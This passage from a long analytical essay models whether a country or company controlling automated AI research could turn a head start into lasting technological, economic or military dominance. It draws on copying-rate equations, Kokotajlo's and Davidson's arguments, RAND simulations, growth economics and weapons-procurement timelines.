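Software is different because it needs almost no manufacturing. The leader could use a new hacking tool on the day its AI finished writing it, months before the rival's automated research started.

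### Adding copying

So far the rival has learned nothing from the leader. Let c be the rate at which it copies, so that over any short period it picks up a fraction of the gap equal to c times the length of the period in years. If c is 1 and the leader stops inventing, copying alone halves the gap in about eight months. Writing G for the gap, before the rival automates

dG/dt = (s − 1) − cG

The first term is what the leader's faster research adds each year and the second is what copying takes away. Starting from no gap, the solution at the end of the head start is

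G = ((s − 1)/c) × (1 − e^(−cL))

After the rival automates, the two sides' research cancels out, so only copying changes the gap. Copying shrinks it by a factor of e^c every year.

With s = 10 and c = 1, the gap after six months is about 3.5 years instead of 4.5. A year later it has fallen to about 1.3 years. At ten times the old pace, the rival could develop the technology it still lacks on its own in seven weeks.

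| Copying rate c (per year) | s = 10, L = half a year: gap when the rival automates | One year later | s = 400, L = a quarter: gap when the rival automates | One year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 years | 4.5 years | 100 years | 100 years |
| 0.2 | 4.3 years | 3.5 years | 97 years | 80 years |
| 1 | 3.5 years | 1.3 years | 88 years | 32 years |
| 3 | 2.3 years | 0.1 years | 70 years | 3.5 years |

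Copying narrows the gap only slightly during a short head start, but much more afterwards. It also limits the gap to (s − 1)/c. With s = 10 and c = 1, the leader can't get more than nine years ahead, however long the rival takes to automate, because at that point the rival copies nine years' worth of progress a year.

The model probably overstates how much a rival can gain by copying when the gap is very wide. It assumes that copying is equally effective whether the rival is three years behind or ninety, but a shipyard of 1850 could have done little with the drawings of a nuclear submarine. It also assumes that the rival has something to copy. A leader can prevent that by keeping an invention inside the laboratory, but then it gets no use out of the invention either.

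### If the leader keeps getting faster

If the automated research includes AI research, s may rise as the systems improve themselves. Suppose that the rival goes through the same improvements L years later, and leave copying aside. The gap is then

(leader's average speed-up over the most recent period of length L − 1) × L

With a head start of half a year, an average speed-up of 10 produces a technological gap of 4.5 years. If the average over the latest half-year has risen to 40, the gap is 19.5 years, although the rival is still less than six months behind on the calendar. If new ideas get harder to find and the speed-up falls to 3, the gap shrinks to one year even if nobody copies the leader's work.

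The rival might also never match the leader's speed. If the leader ran at 12 and the rival at 10, the leader would add two years to the gap every year, and with c = 1 the gap would settle at two years instead of disappearing. Unequal computing power could easily cause this. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Companies with more computing power can use more copies of their best models for their own research. In April 2026, Epoch thought this effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing, and expected it to grow within a few years.

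### Kokotajlo's case for a lasting lead, and his correction

The answer now depends on how large c is. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could keep its lead even in a crowded field. By a soft takeoff he means that AI transforms the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people expected no single winner in such a world, since every project would have rivals only slightly behind it. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

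He began with military history, noting that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. He guessed that the Germany of 1939, sent back in time, would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the entire world of 1910. If so, a thirty-year lead would have been enough to conquer the world during the industrial era. When progress is 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is between four months and three years.

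Kokotajlo used a toy model to show that a project can get far ahead without inventing more than everyone else combined. Each project makes discoveries and either publishes them or keeps them secret, and it can use all public ideas plus its own secret ones. Say there are 1,000 public ideas, the leader has 100 secret ones, and ten rivals have 50 secret ones each. The rivals hold 500 secrets between them, but each can use only 1,050 ideas, while the leader can use 1,100. If having more ideas also speeds up discovery, the leader's advantage grows.

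This works only if the project keeps its discoveries secret. Kokotajlo expected leaks and successful spying to become only slightly more common, because the people and institutions involved would be much the same as today. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make its first bomb. He also thought that investors, a parent company or a government could support a project for about five years without making it sell its best discoveries. He argued that one AI project would leak far less than an entire economy such as England's, which tried to keep its early industrial technology at home but failed when spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise.

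In terms of the formula, he claims that s could increase tenfold or a hundredfold while c stayed roughly constant, which would raise the upper limit on the gap by almost the same factor.

A few months later, Kokotajlo found a big mistake in his own argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is short for decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. He pictures two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the acceleration came from a wind blowing equally on both cars, the distance would grow only slightly and the lead in seconds would shrink dramatically. The wind represents published work, from which the leading project might take 90% of its new ideas. If everyone innovates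 ten times faster, a project needs to hoard ten times as many ideas to stay three years ahead. He concluded that faster progress, when many projects share in it, automatically makes it harder for any of them to gain a decisive advantage.

The correction weakens the case for a lone controller less. While only one side has automated research, nearly all the extra progress comes from that side's own laboratories, so the rival benefits little. Kokotajlo still thought that a single corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. The rival benefits more once it automates too, or once the leader starts publishing and selling what it finds.

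One reader asked him whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas, and he agreed that it might. This would make a huge difference if research were so fast that the leader was a century ahead in ideas but only three months ahead on the calendar. A weapon from a century ahead might decide a war in an afternoon, but the leader would have to finish building it and use it within three months, before the rival had one too.

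### Whether secrets escape from an automated laboratory

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the AI research organisation Forethought, takes copying much more seriously. His *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) is about economic growth after general AI arrives, and he finds the spread of technology between countries the hardest objection to dismiss. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades partly because they could adopt technologies that others had already developed. He sees the same pattern in AI. OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first reasoning model, with a graph of how performance rose with computing, was enough to make similar models much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques.

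Customers who buy an AI service can train their own models on its answers, and those who buy a chip, a phone or a robot can take it apart. A government that wanted to prevent this would have to block sales that its own companies were competing to make. Davidson doubts that the United States would be coordinated enough to do so unless a small group had seized power or the country was acting with its allies against authoritarian rivals.

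He adds that no single country has most of the world's workers and factories, so the leader would make the most money by combining its AI with other countries' labour and machines. For example, American AI might teach German workers to build better robots with German equipment. Even if American companies took most of the profit, the new robots and the factories that made them would be in Germany.

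Kokotajlo disagreed with him, for much the same reason as in 2019. People gossip, change jobs and dismantle products at human speed. If the leader's research runs at a hundred times the old pace, the rival's engineers may finish copying a product long after the leader has replaced it. Automation also removes the people through whom secrets usually escape. When AI systems do the research, few people need to know the important results, so a rival has hardly anyone to recruit, and a human spy cannot take the place of an AI researcher.

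Davidson accepted that spying would become harder, but thought it accounted for only a small part of how technology spreads, and that selling and publishing were probably more important. He also asked why AI should speed up invention more than imitation, since an imitator does the same work with extra clues. Kokotajlo was thinking of a rival country whose engineers worked without comparable AI, while Davidson was thinking of one whose AI was nearly as good as the leader's. Kokotajlo granted that if several countries had equally good AI, copying might speed up almost as much as invention.

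That suggests c may be small during the head start and jump when the rival automates. If it went from 1 to 10, the 3.5-year gap in the first example would fall to 1.3 years in about five weeks instead of a year. There is already some evidence that AI is good at working from clues. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, a freely downloadable Chinese model, used published security fixes for Firefox to work out how to attack users who had not yet received them. It produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. Working out a flaw from its fix is easier than working out how to make a jet engine from a finished one, but it is the same kind of task.

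Having fewer people in the laboratory also creates a danger for the leader. A thief can take only part of a human research institute's ability, because much of it lies in the staff's knowledge and habits, but an automated institute keeps nearly everything in files, including the AI models that do the research. A rival that stole those models and had enough computing to run them could automate its own research instead of copying inventions one at a time. This would end the leader's head start, and the technological gap would stop growing unless the leader still did research faster.

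### Why advanced weapons are hard to copy

The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli make the best-known case that copying military technology has become slow. Scholars of international relations had generally assumed that a country behind the frontier can catch up fairly quickly and cheaply by using other people's research, which *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* calls the "advantage of backwardness". Gilli and Gilli reply that weapons have become so much more complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. Before the First World War, Germany built a match for Britain's new battleship, the Dreadnought. A century later, when they wrote, China was struggling to match American fighter jets, despite globalisation and the opportunities for cyber espionage.

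*China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (Gilli and Gilli, *The Diplomat*, 2019) uses jet engines to show why military technology is hard to copy. A single-engine fighter such as the American F-35 has no backup engine, so even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is too high. An imitator therefore has to get every part of the engine right, and the same applies to the aircraft's stealth and software. The Gillis name engines as a field in which Chinese industry was behind.

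Much of the knowledge involved is tacit, a skill that people cannot fully put into words. In War on the Rocks, the Gillis quote former American defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." A spy who steals the drawings of a turbine blade, for example, may still lack the judgement of the people who cast it.

In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), Robert Farley accepts this for very advanced systems that draw on a large part of a country's industry. But he points out that many militarily important technologies, such as cruise missiles, are much easier to master. So c might be as low as 0.2 for a fighter engine and several times higher for a missile or a small drone. These are guesses, since the Gillis did not estimate a rate. If a leader's superiority rested on cheap, simple weapons, rivals would probably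 copy them soon after seeing them.

The Gillis were also writing about human imitators. Automated research could help a rival with the calculations that imitation requires, such as working out why an alloy cracks, but it would help much less with the practice needed on the factory floor.

### What the lag between AI models suggests

The best current measurements of copying come from AI models. Epoch AI compares the strongest closed models, which their makers keep on their own computers, with the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download. For each day between January and late May 2026, it took the best open model and found the last date on which the best model in the world had not been significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. The lag rose to six months when an open model counted as having caught up only if its estimated score was higher.

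Epoch warns that even this may be too short. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their makers tune them for the public ones. The leading companies also do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. However, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged that the newest open models really could do many of the coding and other tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue soar.

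Other comparisons give similar figures. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the best open model six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare using closed models before attackers have equally strong ones without safeguards. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, open and closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

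A lag gives a rough value for the copying rate, c. If a follower stayed a constant distance behind by copying alone, c would equal one divided by the lag in years. Four months gives c = 3, seven months about 1.7, and fourteen months about 0.9. Real followers also invent things, so their copying rate is lower than this. A value of 1 therefore looks about right, but only for AI that its makers sell and talk about.

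According to Epoch AI, AI knowledge spreads when researchers gossip and change employers, when competitors reconstruct methods from public information, and when companies train their models on the output of better ones. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But even a competitor that learned the whole method on the day of release might need three months to train its own model, while the leader kept improving its own. Epoch doubts that copying can make up for having a tenth of the leader's computing power. It also notes that a leader can withhold its best models or offer them only to selected customers, which would prevent others from training on their output.

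The lag is also the best available guide to L, since the systems that do the research are themselves AI models. If rivals got automated research four to seven months after the leader, a speed-up of 10 would give a gap of about three to five years before any copying. The longest Chinese lag, fourteen months, would give a gap of ten and a half years. None of these figures is close to a century. A larger gap would need a much higher speed-up, or a leader that hid its systems well enough to extend its head start beyond any lag Epoch has measured.

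### When people have to build the inventions

Kokotajlo's point that automated laboratories have few people in them is most convincing while the inventions stay in the data centre. Without general AI, the inventions must leave it to give the controller much power. A new jet engine needs machinists, inspectors, suppliers of special alloys, pilots and mechanics. Each of them learns something about it, and a rival can hire or bribe them just as it could before. Automation may have cut the number of researchers who know the secret from thousands to a handful, but it has not reduced the much larger number of people who build and operate the result.

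His argument about human speed is more convincing, at least when the rival has no automated research of its own. If the rival has it, the Gillis' argument is stronger. Even if the rival's AI works out exactly how the engine functions, the rival's workers still have to learn to make it, and more automated research will not help them learn much faster.

The leader's own workers face the same problem, though. Its AI may design a turbine blade in an afternoon, but they must then learn to cast thousands of them without flaws. The leader could save time by using experienced factories abroad, as Davidson expects, but it would then be training foreign workers in the skills that are hardest to steal. Or it could build at home, perhaps with export controls to keep the equipment there, but this would take longer.

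Suppose that s is 10, the head start is half a year, and c is only 0.2 because the engine is very hard to copy. The leader is then 4.3 years ahead when the rival automates its research. If the leader starts building its first new engine on the day its own automated research begins, and needs three years to field it, the rival will have had automated research for two and a half years by then, and the gap between their designs will have shrunk to 2.6 years. Secret software, by contrast, would have been ready before the rival automated its research.

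## Whether inventions alone bring economic dominance

A technological lead of several years does not immediately make a country several times richer. For the economy, the third and fourth premises together mean that inventions raise the controller's output soon enough, and by enough, to leave rivals far behind. Davidson and RAND have each described in detail how a leader in AI might pull that far ahead. Both assume that AI can replace human workers in general, so neither argument applies directly to a controller whose AI only does research.

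### How one country could outgrow the world

Economies have mostly grown exponentially, by a roughly constant percentage each year. If the American economy is eight times the size of Britain's and both grow at the same rate, it will still be eight times the size in a century. In his essay for Forethought, Davidson argues that general AI would end this pattern. Once machines can do any job, a country can spend its output on more workers, who produce more output, which pays for still more workers. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets bigger, so the bigger country grows faster. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

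Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. If one country starts out twice as large as another, its output in this formula runs off to infinity at a moment when the smaller country's has merely doubled. Real economies would hit physical limits first. But Davidson thinks a country could reach almost all of world output if its economy came to double every couple of years, and he finds doubling times of weeks plausible in the long run. He adds that most economists do not expect general AI to speed growth up much.

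Trade among other countries makes it harder for one country to outgrow them. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if everyone else traded freely, they would form an economy three times as large and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with allies. Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (Eight times a quarter is more than total world output, so the comparison presumably uses the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would rise from 1:3 to 8:3.) The United States and its allies already produce more than half, but a bare majority would pull ahead very slowly. In Davidson's formula, if a bloc starts with 51%, the output of the other 49% grows about 25-fold before the bloc's output becomes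 infinite.

No country makes everything it needs. If the United States cut itself off from the Dutch company ASML, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows about making chips before it could produce more of them. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third. A country that had more than half of world output before would still have more than half afterwards, and it could threaten to end trade to get better terms from its partners. He expects the loss to look small, because an economy that doubles every year or every few weeks would soon make it up. The loss would be much greater with human workers, who would take years to rebuild a chip industry while voters felt the effects.

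Davidson worries more about copying than about trade or self-sufficiency, but he also considers whether countries would hesitate to set a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and everyone might foresee this and refuse to start. But allies with a common ideology may trust one another not to repeat the process, and a single country's government can stop its regions from trying it.

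In an appendix, Davidson considers whether one company could outgrow the world, which he thinks is unlikely but "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating AI research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would also need more than half of the world's physical capital (factories, machines and buildings), which he values at about $400 trillion. He supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of it and keeps its monopoly for another nine months. If its machines could build copies of themselves every month, the trillion would double nine times and reach $512 trillion. But he estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after general AI arrived, which would give the company only $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later decided that AI would probably be stronger by then than he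 had assumed, which makes faster doubling more plausible.

### RAND's model of a widening lead

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, asks when a temporary lead in general AI keeps growing after the head start is over. The RAND model has a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them: how good their technology is (T), how widely they use AI in the economy (D, for deployment), and how much hardware they have to run it on (H). The gaps are logarithms of ratios, so 0 means that the two sides are level and 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much. Leaving out the temporary bonuses of the head start, the equations are

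dT/dt = aT + bD

dD/dt = qT − fD − (a brake when D exceeds H)

dH/dt = rI − wH

where I is the income gap. If investment responds quickly, I is simply T + D.

The number a matters most. If it is negative, copying closes the technology gap. At −0.14, half the gap disappears in five years. If it is positive, the leader's better AI helps it build still better AI, and the wider the gap, the faster it grows. Three other terms link the gaps to one another. The leader learns how to improve its AI from widespread use (b), better AI gets used more widely (q), and higher income pays for more hardware (r). The terms f and w measure how quickly the follower catches up in deployment and hardware. When hardware runs short, the leader learns nothing from extra demand for AI, because only AI that is running produces experience.

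A lead can grow even if a is negative. For example, suppose the technology and deployment gaps would each shrink by 20% a year on their own (a = −0.2 and f = 0.2), but b and q, the rates at which each gap adds to the other, are both 0.3. Each gap then adds more to the other than copying takes away, and the lead grows by about 10% a year. With enough hardware, the lead grows whenever b times q exceeds f times the size of a. Where hardware is scarce, the leader can get a similar effect by spending its extra income on chips and data centres that the follower cannot afford.

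Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of twenty years each, drawing most of the numbers at random from wide ranges. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly. Depending on the combination, the leader became at least a hundred times richer than the follower in 39% to 62% of runs. To get that far ahead in twenty years, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. In roughly a fifth of runs, the two sides moved back towards parity. The remaining runs were unstable in theory, but the leader was on average only 30% richer after twenty years.

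These percentages depend on the ranges from which Sytsma drew the numbers, above all the range for a, so they are not probabilities that anything will happen. Every value of a from −0.30 to 0.50 was equally likely, so a was positive, making technology self-reinforcing, in 62.5% of draws, or about 2,500 runs. Of the 2,024 runs that ended in a hundredfold gap, 1,942, or 96%, had a positive a. This means that about 78% of the runs with self-reinforcing technology reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 5% or 6% of the others. If a had been positive in only a tenth of the runs, and these two rates had stayed the same, the overall figure would have been about 13% instead of 51%.

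The upper limit of 0.50 rests on assumptions. Sytsma took an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months and assumed that automating AI research would make it improve four times as fast. He then assumed that half of this extra progress matters to the wider economy and that a quarter of the advantage survives copying. The estimate also assumes that only the leader has automated AI research. Yet the model can keep the resulting value for twenty years, while rivals' AI models have recently trailed by months. The calculation also gives a fixed amount by which the gap widens each year, whereas the model multiplies that number by the size of the gap. The two agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

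### How often the follower can still stop it

Sytsma then took the runs that ended in a hundredfold gap and let the follower intervene once the leader was five times richer. One strategy, full-stack denial, combines controls on advanced chips with limits on the leader's supply chains and building programme. The other, ecosystem containment, is meant to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through technical standards, procurement rules and vendor restrictions. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the follower avoided the hundredfold gap.

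| Strategy and type of run | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, technology self-reinforcing | 3.0% | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Containment, technology self-reinforcing | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Denial, technology not self-reinforcing | 30.1% | 67.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, technology not self-reinforcing | 9.6% | 14.5% | 19.3% |

Acting earlier helps the follower. In the runs with self-reinforcing technology, strong denial succeeded about a quarter of the time if it began while the gap was still small.

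The contrast between 12% and 93% follows largely from how Sytsma represented the policies. Even strong denial lowers *a* by only 0.06. If *a* is 0.30, it falls to 0.24 and the technology gap is still self-reinforcing. If *a* is already negative, weakening the other links can be enough to make the lead shrink. The 93% also comes from only about eighty runs. In practice, a follower can deny the leader only things the follower controls, so denial could work for a country that makes an essential chip component but not for one that buys its chips from the leader.

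### If people still do most of the work

Sytsma's main model treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour, and each AI worker does the work of between one and sixteen people. Appendix B of the report relaxes the assumption of perfect substitution by using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose a country already has AI labour equal to nine times its human workforce and doubles it. If AI and people are perfect substitutes, total effective labour rises by 90%. If the elasticity is 2, it rises by 72%. If the elasticity is 0.5, it rises by only 5%, because nearly everything AI could add depends on people doing other work first.

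Sytsma concludes that imperfect substitution need not prevent a decisive economic advantage, and that its dampening effect disappears once AI dominates the workforce. This is true only if the elasticity of substitution is above 1. Below 1, each addition of AI matters less than the one before. The evidence on AI is too thin to say which case applies, but economists have estimated an elasticity of about 0.7 between labour and ordinary machinery in American manufacturing.

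A controller without general AI is in an even harder position, because its AI does not work in the factories, which removes most of the deployment gap. The technology gap remains, and in Sytsma's model a positive value of *a* could widen it without any AI workers. Whether that is realistic depends on how inventions feed back into research when people still make everything else.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, argue that progress may be held back by whatever is essential and hard to improve. In one of their examples, which is almost exactly the case here, machines do all the research while people make all the goods. Income then in theory reaches infinity at a definite date, but only if each discovery makes the next one easier.

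A slightly fuller illustration in the same manner shows what this depends on. Let

Y = A^σ K^α L^(1−α)

dA/dt = δR^λ A^φ

Y is output, A is the stock of ideas, K is capital and R is research effort. L, which earlier stood for the head start, is now human labour and is fixed. The exponent α is capital's share of income, σ measures how strongly ideas raise output, λ measures how well extra effort turns into ideas, and δ is a constant. φ is positive if old ideas make new ones easier to find and negative if they make them harder to find. Since the researchers are machines, R is proportional to K.

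Now follow 1% more ideas around the loop. Output rises, people save and invest part of the increase, and capital eventually ends up σ/(1−α) per cent higher. Each extra 1% of capital brings 1% more research effort, which eventually produces λ/(1−φ) per cent more ideas. Growth keeps accelerating only if the loop returns more than it started with, that is, if

λσ / ((1−φ)(1−α)) > 1

The hardest number to pin down is 1 − φ, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, show that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity has halved about every 13 years. In a working-paper version of the study, they estimate 1 − φ at 3.4 for the whole economy. With σ and λ equal to 1 and α equal to 1/3, the loop's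 value is 1/(3.4 × 2/3), or about 0.44. The extra 1% of ideas therefore leads to a further 0.44%, then 0.19%, and the effect soon fades.

The result is fairly robust but not certain. Any value of 1 − φ above 1.5 keeps the loop below 1. Bloom and colleagues also looked at individual firms and found values between 0.9 and 1.8, which would put the loop between 0.8 and 1.7. But they measured firms' progress mainly by sales, stock-market value and employment, and a firm can increase all of these by taking customers from its competitors, which the world economy as a whole cannot do. Aghion and colleagues show that growth can explode when machines do only half of the tasks in both production and research. In their example φ is 1/2, whereas the estimate of 3.4 implies a φ of −2.4.

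If machines replace labour as well, output becomes A^σ K and this obstacle disappears. Returns to capital stop diminishing because added machines no longer depend on a fixed number of workers. If people invest 20% of output and each dollar of capital produces 50 cents a year, capital grows by 10% a year. If new ideas raise the 50 cents to a dollar, capital grows by 20% a year. Output growth therefore keeps speeding up as long as A keeps growing, even if ideas keep getting harder to find.

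### A large jump without lasting acceleration

An economy can fail the growth condition and still gain a great deal from automated research. Suppose productivity is growing by 1.5% a year when automation raises research effort a hundredfold overnight, and effort then stays at that level. If 1 − φ is 3.4 and factories adopt every new idea immediately, productivity changes as follows.

| Time since automation | Productivity compared with the start |
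|---|---|
| Half a year | 1.45 times |
| 1 year | 1.7 times |
| 5 years | 2.6 times |
| 10 years | 3.2 times |

The first year brings about 35 years of progress at the old pace, but the next four years together bring only 29, because the easier ideas are gone. A 100-fold speed-up therefore does not last unless research effort keeps growing.

A country that starts with a quarter of world output would raise its share to just under a third with a half-year head start. If the rival then automated on the same scale, the leader's productivity advantage would fall from 44% to about 11% after one year and under 3% after five, even if the rival copied nothing. Half a year's extra research would matter less over time because both sides would be working on increasingly hard problems.

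After a five-year monopoly, however, the same country would have about 45% of world output, and perhaps more than half once investment had caught up with the new technology. So a head start of several years would be enough to reach Davidson's threshold, even without accelerating growth. But recent lags between AI models are much shorter, and real economies take time to adopt inventions.

Better research hardware could make the jump last longer. In the illustration so far, a dollar of capital always buys the same amount of research. If each 1% improvement in technology also lets a dollar of hardware do θ% more research, the term 1 − φ in the growth condition becomes 1 − φ − λθ. With the numbers above, growth accelerates if θ is greater than 1.9.

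Bloom and colleagues found that chip density grew by 35% a year, while the productivity of the whole economy grew by about 1.5%. Ideas also get harder to find much more slowly in chips, where 1 − φ is only 0.2, than in the economy as a whole. The strongest feedback available to a controller without general AI would come from automated chip research that ran on the chips it was improving. A 1% better chip would then mean 1% more research, which could eventually make chips another 5% better.

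However, the feedback depends on chip plants, which people still build. Sytsma cites construction times of two and a half to six and a half years. Chip research also involves more than computing, so faster chips would not speed up all of it. Productivity in the wider economy also grows more slowly than research effort. At a value of 3.4, research effort has to grow by 34% a year for productivity to grow by 10%.

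### How much of growth comes from research

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that people overrate research as a source of wealth. They cite an official estimate that privately funded research added about 0.2 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1988 and 2022, and reckon that public research added roughly as much again. Together, the two account for about a fifth of labour productivity growth, which averaged 1.9% a year. About half came from giving workers more and better equipment, and the remainder from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

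They also estimate that 1% more labour raises American output by about 0.6%, roughly five times as much as 1% more research does. Businesses spend about twenty times as much on labour overall as on research labour. If AI could do both research and other work, its owners would therefore earn most of their money from the other work. Much of the benefit of an invention also goes to people other than the inventor, which is a problem for a company that wants to dominate, and for a state when those people live abroad.

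The estimate that 1 − φ is 3.4 may overstate the contribution of research, because it attributes to research all growth in total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and equipment do not explain. Epoch AI attributes about half of it to research. If that is right, 1 − φ doubles to 6.8 and the growth loop's value falls from 0.44 to 0.22.

Erdil and Barnett also doubt that research will be automated first. They judged that only six of 14 tasks medical scientists do, and only one of the five most important, could be done with abstract reasoning alone. The others involved work such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. They argue that by the time AI can do all this, it will already have taken over many other, more routine jobs, and the public will have noticed.

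The comparison with broad automation weakens the case for a controller of automated research less than it seems to. By hypothesis, its AI cannot do everyone's job, so the question is how much growth research would bring on its own. Erdil and Barnett concede that a technology that automated all research and nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. If a country with a quarter of world output grew five percentage points a year faster than everyone else, it would reach half of world output in about 22 years. That would be extraordinary, but rivals would have two decades to copy it, catch up or object.

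Past shares may also understate what automated research could do, because no country has ever been able to multiply its number of human researchers by a hundred. Epoch AI reports that the estimates by Bloom and his co-authors imply a 0.3% rise in output for each 1% more research. If that held over a hundredfold increase in research, output would eventually be about four times higher. Economists have observed nothing close to an increase of that size, so this result is a possibility rather than a forecast.

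The order in which AI takes over jobs may vary by field. AI has solved long-standing problems in mathematics before being able to do nearly all human work, which counts against a simple rule that ordinary jobs are automated first. The list of tasks for medical scientists is much better evidence about laboratory science. An average over the whole economy may also hide what matters to a state, since a large improvement in chips can be more useful to it than an equally valuable one in retailing.

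Erdil and Barnett are more sceptical about AI research improving itself, because they think it needs experiments as well as ideas, and running more experiments eventually requires more chips. With an elasticity of 0.7 between ideas and computing, progress from software alone would stall before efficiency had risen tenfold. If they are right, a is unlikely to stay positive for long, and most of the hundredfold gaps in Sytsma's simulations would not arise.

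### Patents, key inputs and cheap energy

A country that controlled automated research might not need to outgrow everyone else if it could own something that everyone had to pay for. Davidson mentions patents among the unclaimed resources that a country could seize. Automated research might produce thousands of them, enough to cover a whole industry. But a patent application has to describe the invention, which helps anyone who wants to copy it, and the owner depends on foreign courts to enforce the patent abroad. A government that believed its economy was at stake could tell its courts to stop enforcing such patents.

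Even a patent that everyone respected would bring in limited income. If a new process made aluminium 20% cheaper, no producer would pay a royalty larger than the saving, because it could go back to the old process. The patent owner could collect most of the gains from progress and become very rich, while its customers stayed about as well off as before. To leave them behind, the owner would have to keep making better inventions or refuse to license the ones it had.

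Control of a physical input is harder to evade, because the owner can stop deliveries. ASML's chipmaking machines are the obvious example. A controller that invented the only practical way to make the next generation of chips could supply its own data centres and refuse its rivals. This resembles the hardware route in Sytsma's model, in which the leader spends its extra income on computing capacity and the follower never catches up. That route accounted for 80 of the 82 hundredfold gaps that arose without self-reinforcing technology.

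ASML's monopoly has not made the Netherlands a dominant power. Chip production also depends on essential steps in many other countries, any of which could retaliate. A rival cut off from the best chips can keep using older ones, run them for longer and have its own researchers work on a substitute. The monopoly is decisive only if its holder can use it to gain a permanent advantage before the rival manages without it.

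Cheap energy would help every industry a little and a few a great deal. If energy made up, say, 6% of an economy's costs, halving its price would save 3%. Even free energy would save only 6% until people had built new plants to use it. The gains would be larger for data centres and metal smelting, and larger still for activities that are too expensive today. But each of these would need equipment and workers to install it.

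In the most extreme case, Davidson suggests, a country with a temporary lead might make it permanent by claiming most of the Sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. He is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of these resources, since other countries would see what was at stake and launch their own missions. The more immediate difficulty for a controller without general AI is that collecting a meaningful share of the Sun's output would take far more equipment than human crews could build, so the machines would have to build one another.

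Machines that copy themselves would therefore change the controller's prospects more than any other invention. They would not have to be general AI, because a factory that reproduces itself needs only the skills used in the factory, its mines and its power plants. They would still remove the limit a fixed workforce places on growth, at least in the industries they covered. People would have to build the first ones, and after that the doubling time would matter most. At Davidson's estimate of about a year, $1 trillion of such machines would take almost nine years to exceed the $400 trillion of physical capital in the rest of the world, even if the rest of the world added nothing in the meantime.

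## Whether inventions alone bring military dominance

A country can be a military threat without having the largest economy. In 1938 Japan had about half the population of the United States and a tenth of its output, yet, as Daniels and Chang point out in *National Power After AI* (2021), it built a navy that could challenge the Americans in war. A controller of automated research might hope to do the same by inventing superior weapons, without waiting decades for its economy to outgrow all others. Japan's example is not very encouraging, however, because it lost the war. To do better, the controller would have to field its weapons before rivals caught up, and those weapons would have to defeat every rival, including those with nuclear missiles.

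### From a design to a fielded force

Suppose an AI system designs a sensor that can detect submarines from much further away than today's sensors can. Engineers build a prototype and discover that the housing leaks, or that the ship's own machinery drowns out the signal. They fix the problem and test the sensor in warm and cold water, in storms and near busy shipping lanes. Suppliers then have to expand to make the parts before a factory can build thousands of sensors. Crews have to learn to operate and repair them, and to tell a submarine from a whale. Finally, the navy needs a doctrine, an agreed way of using the equipment, which covers who is told about a contact, who may act on it, and what the rest of the fleet does differently.

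Major weapons programmes usually take a decade or more. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in July 2026 that the Pentagon's most expensive programmes take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability. The Pentagon also has a faster route, intended to take five years, but some programmes entered it with technologies that were not ready.

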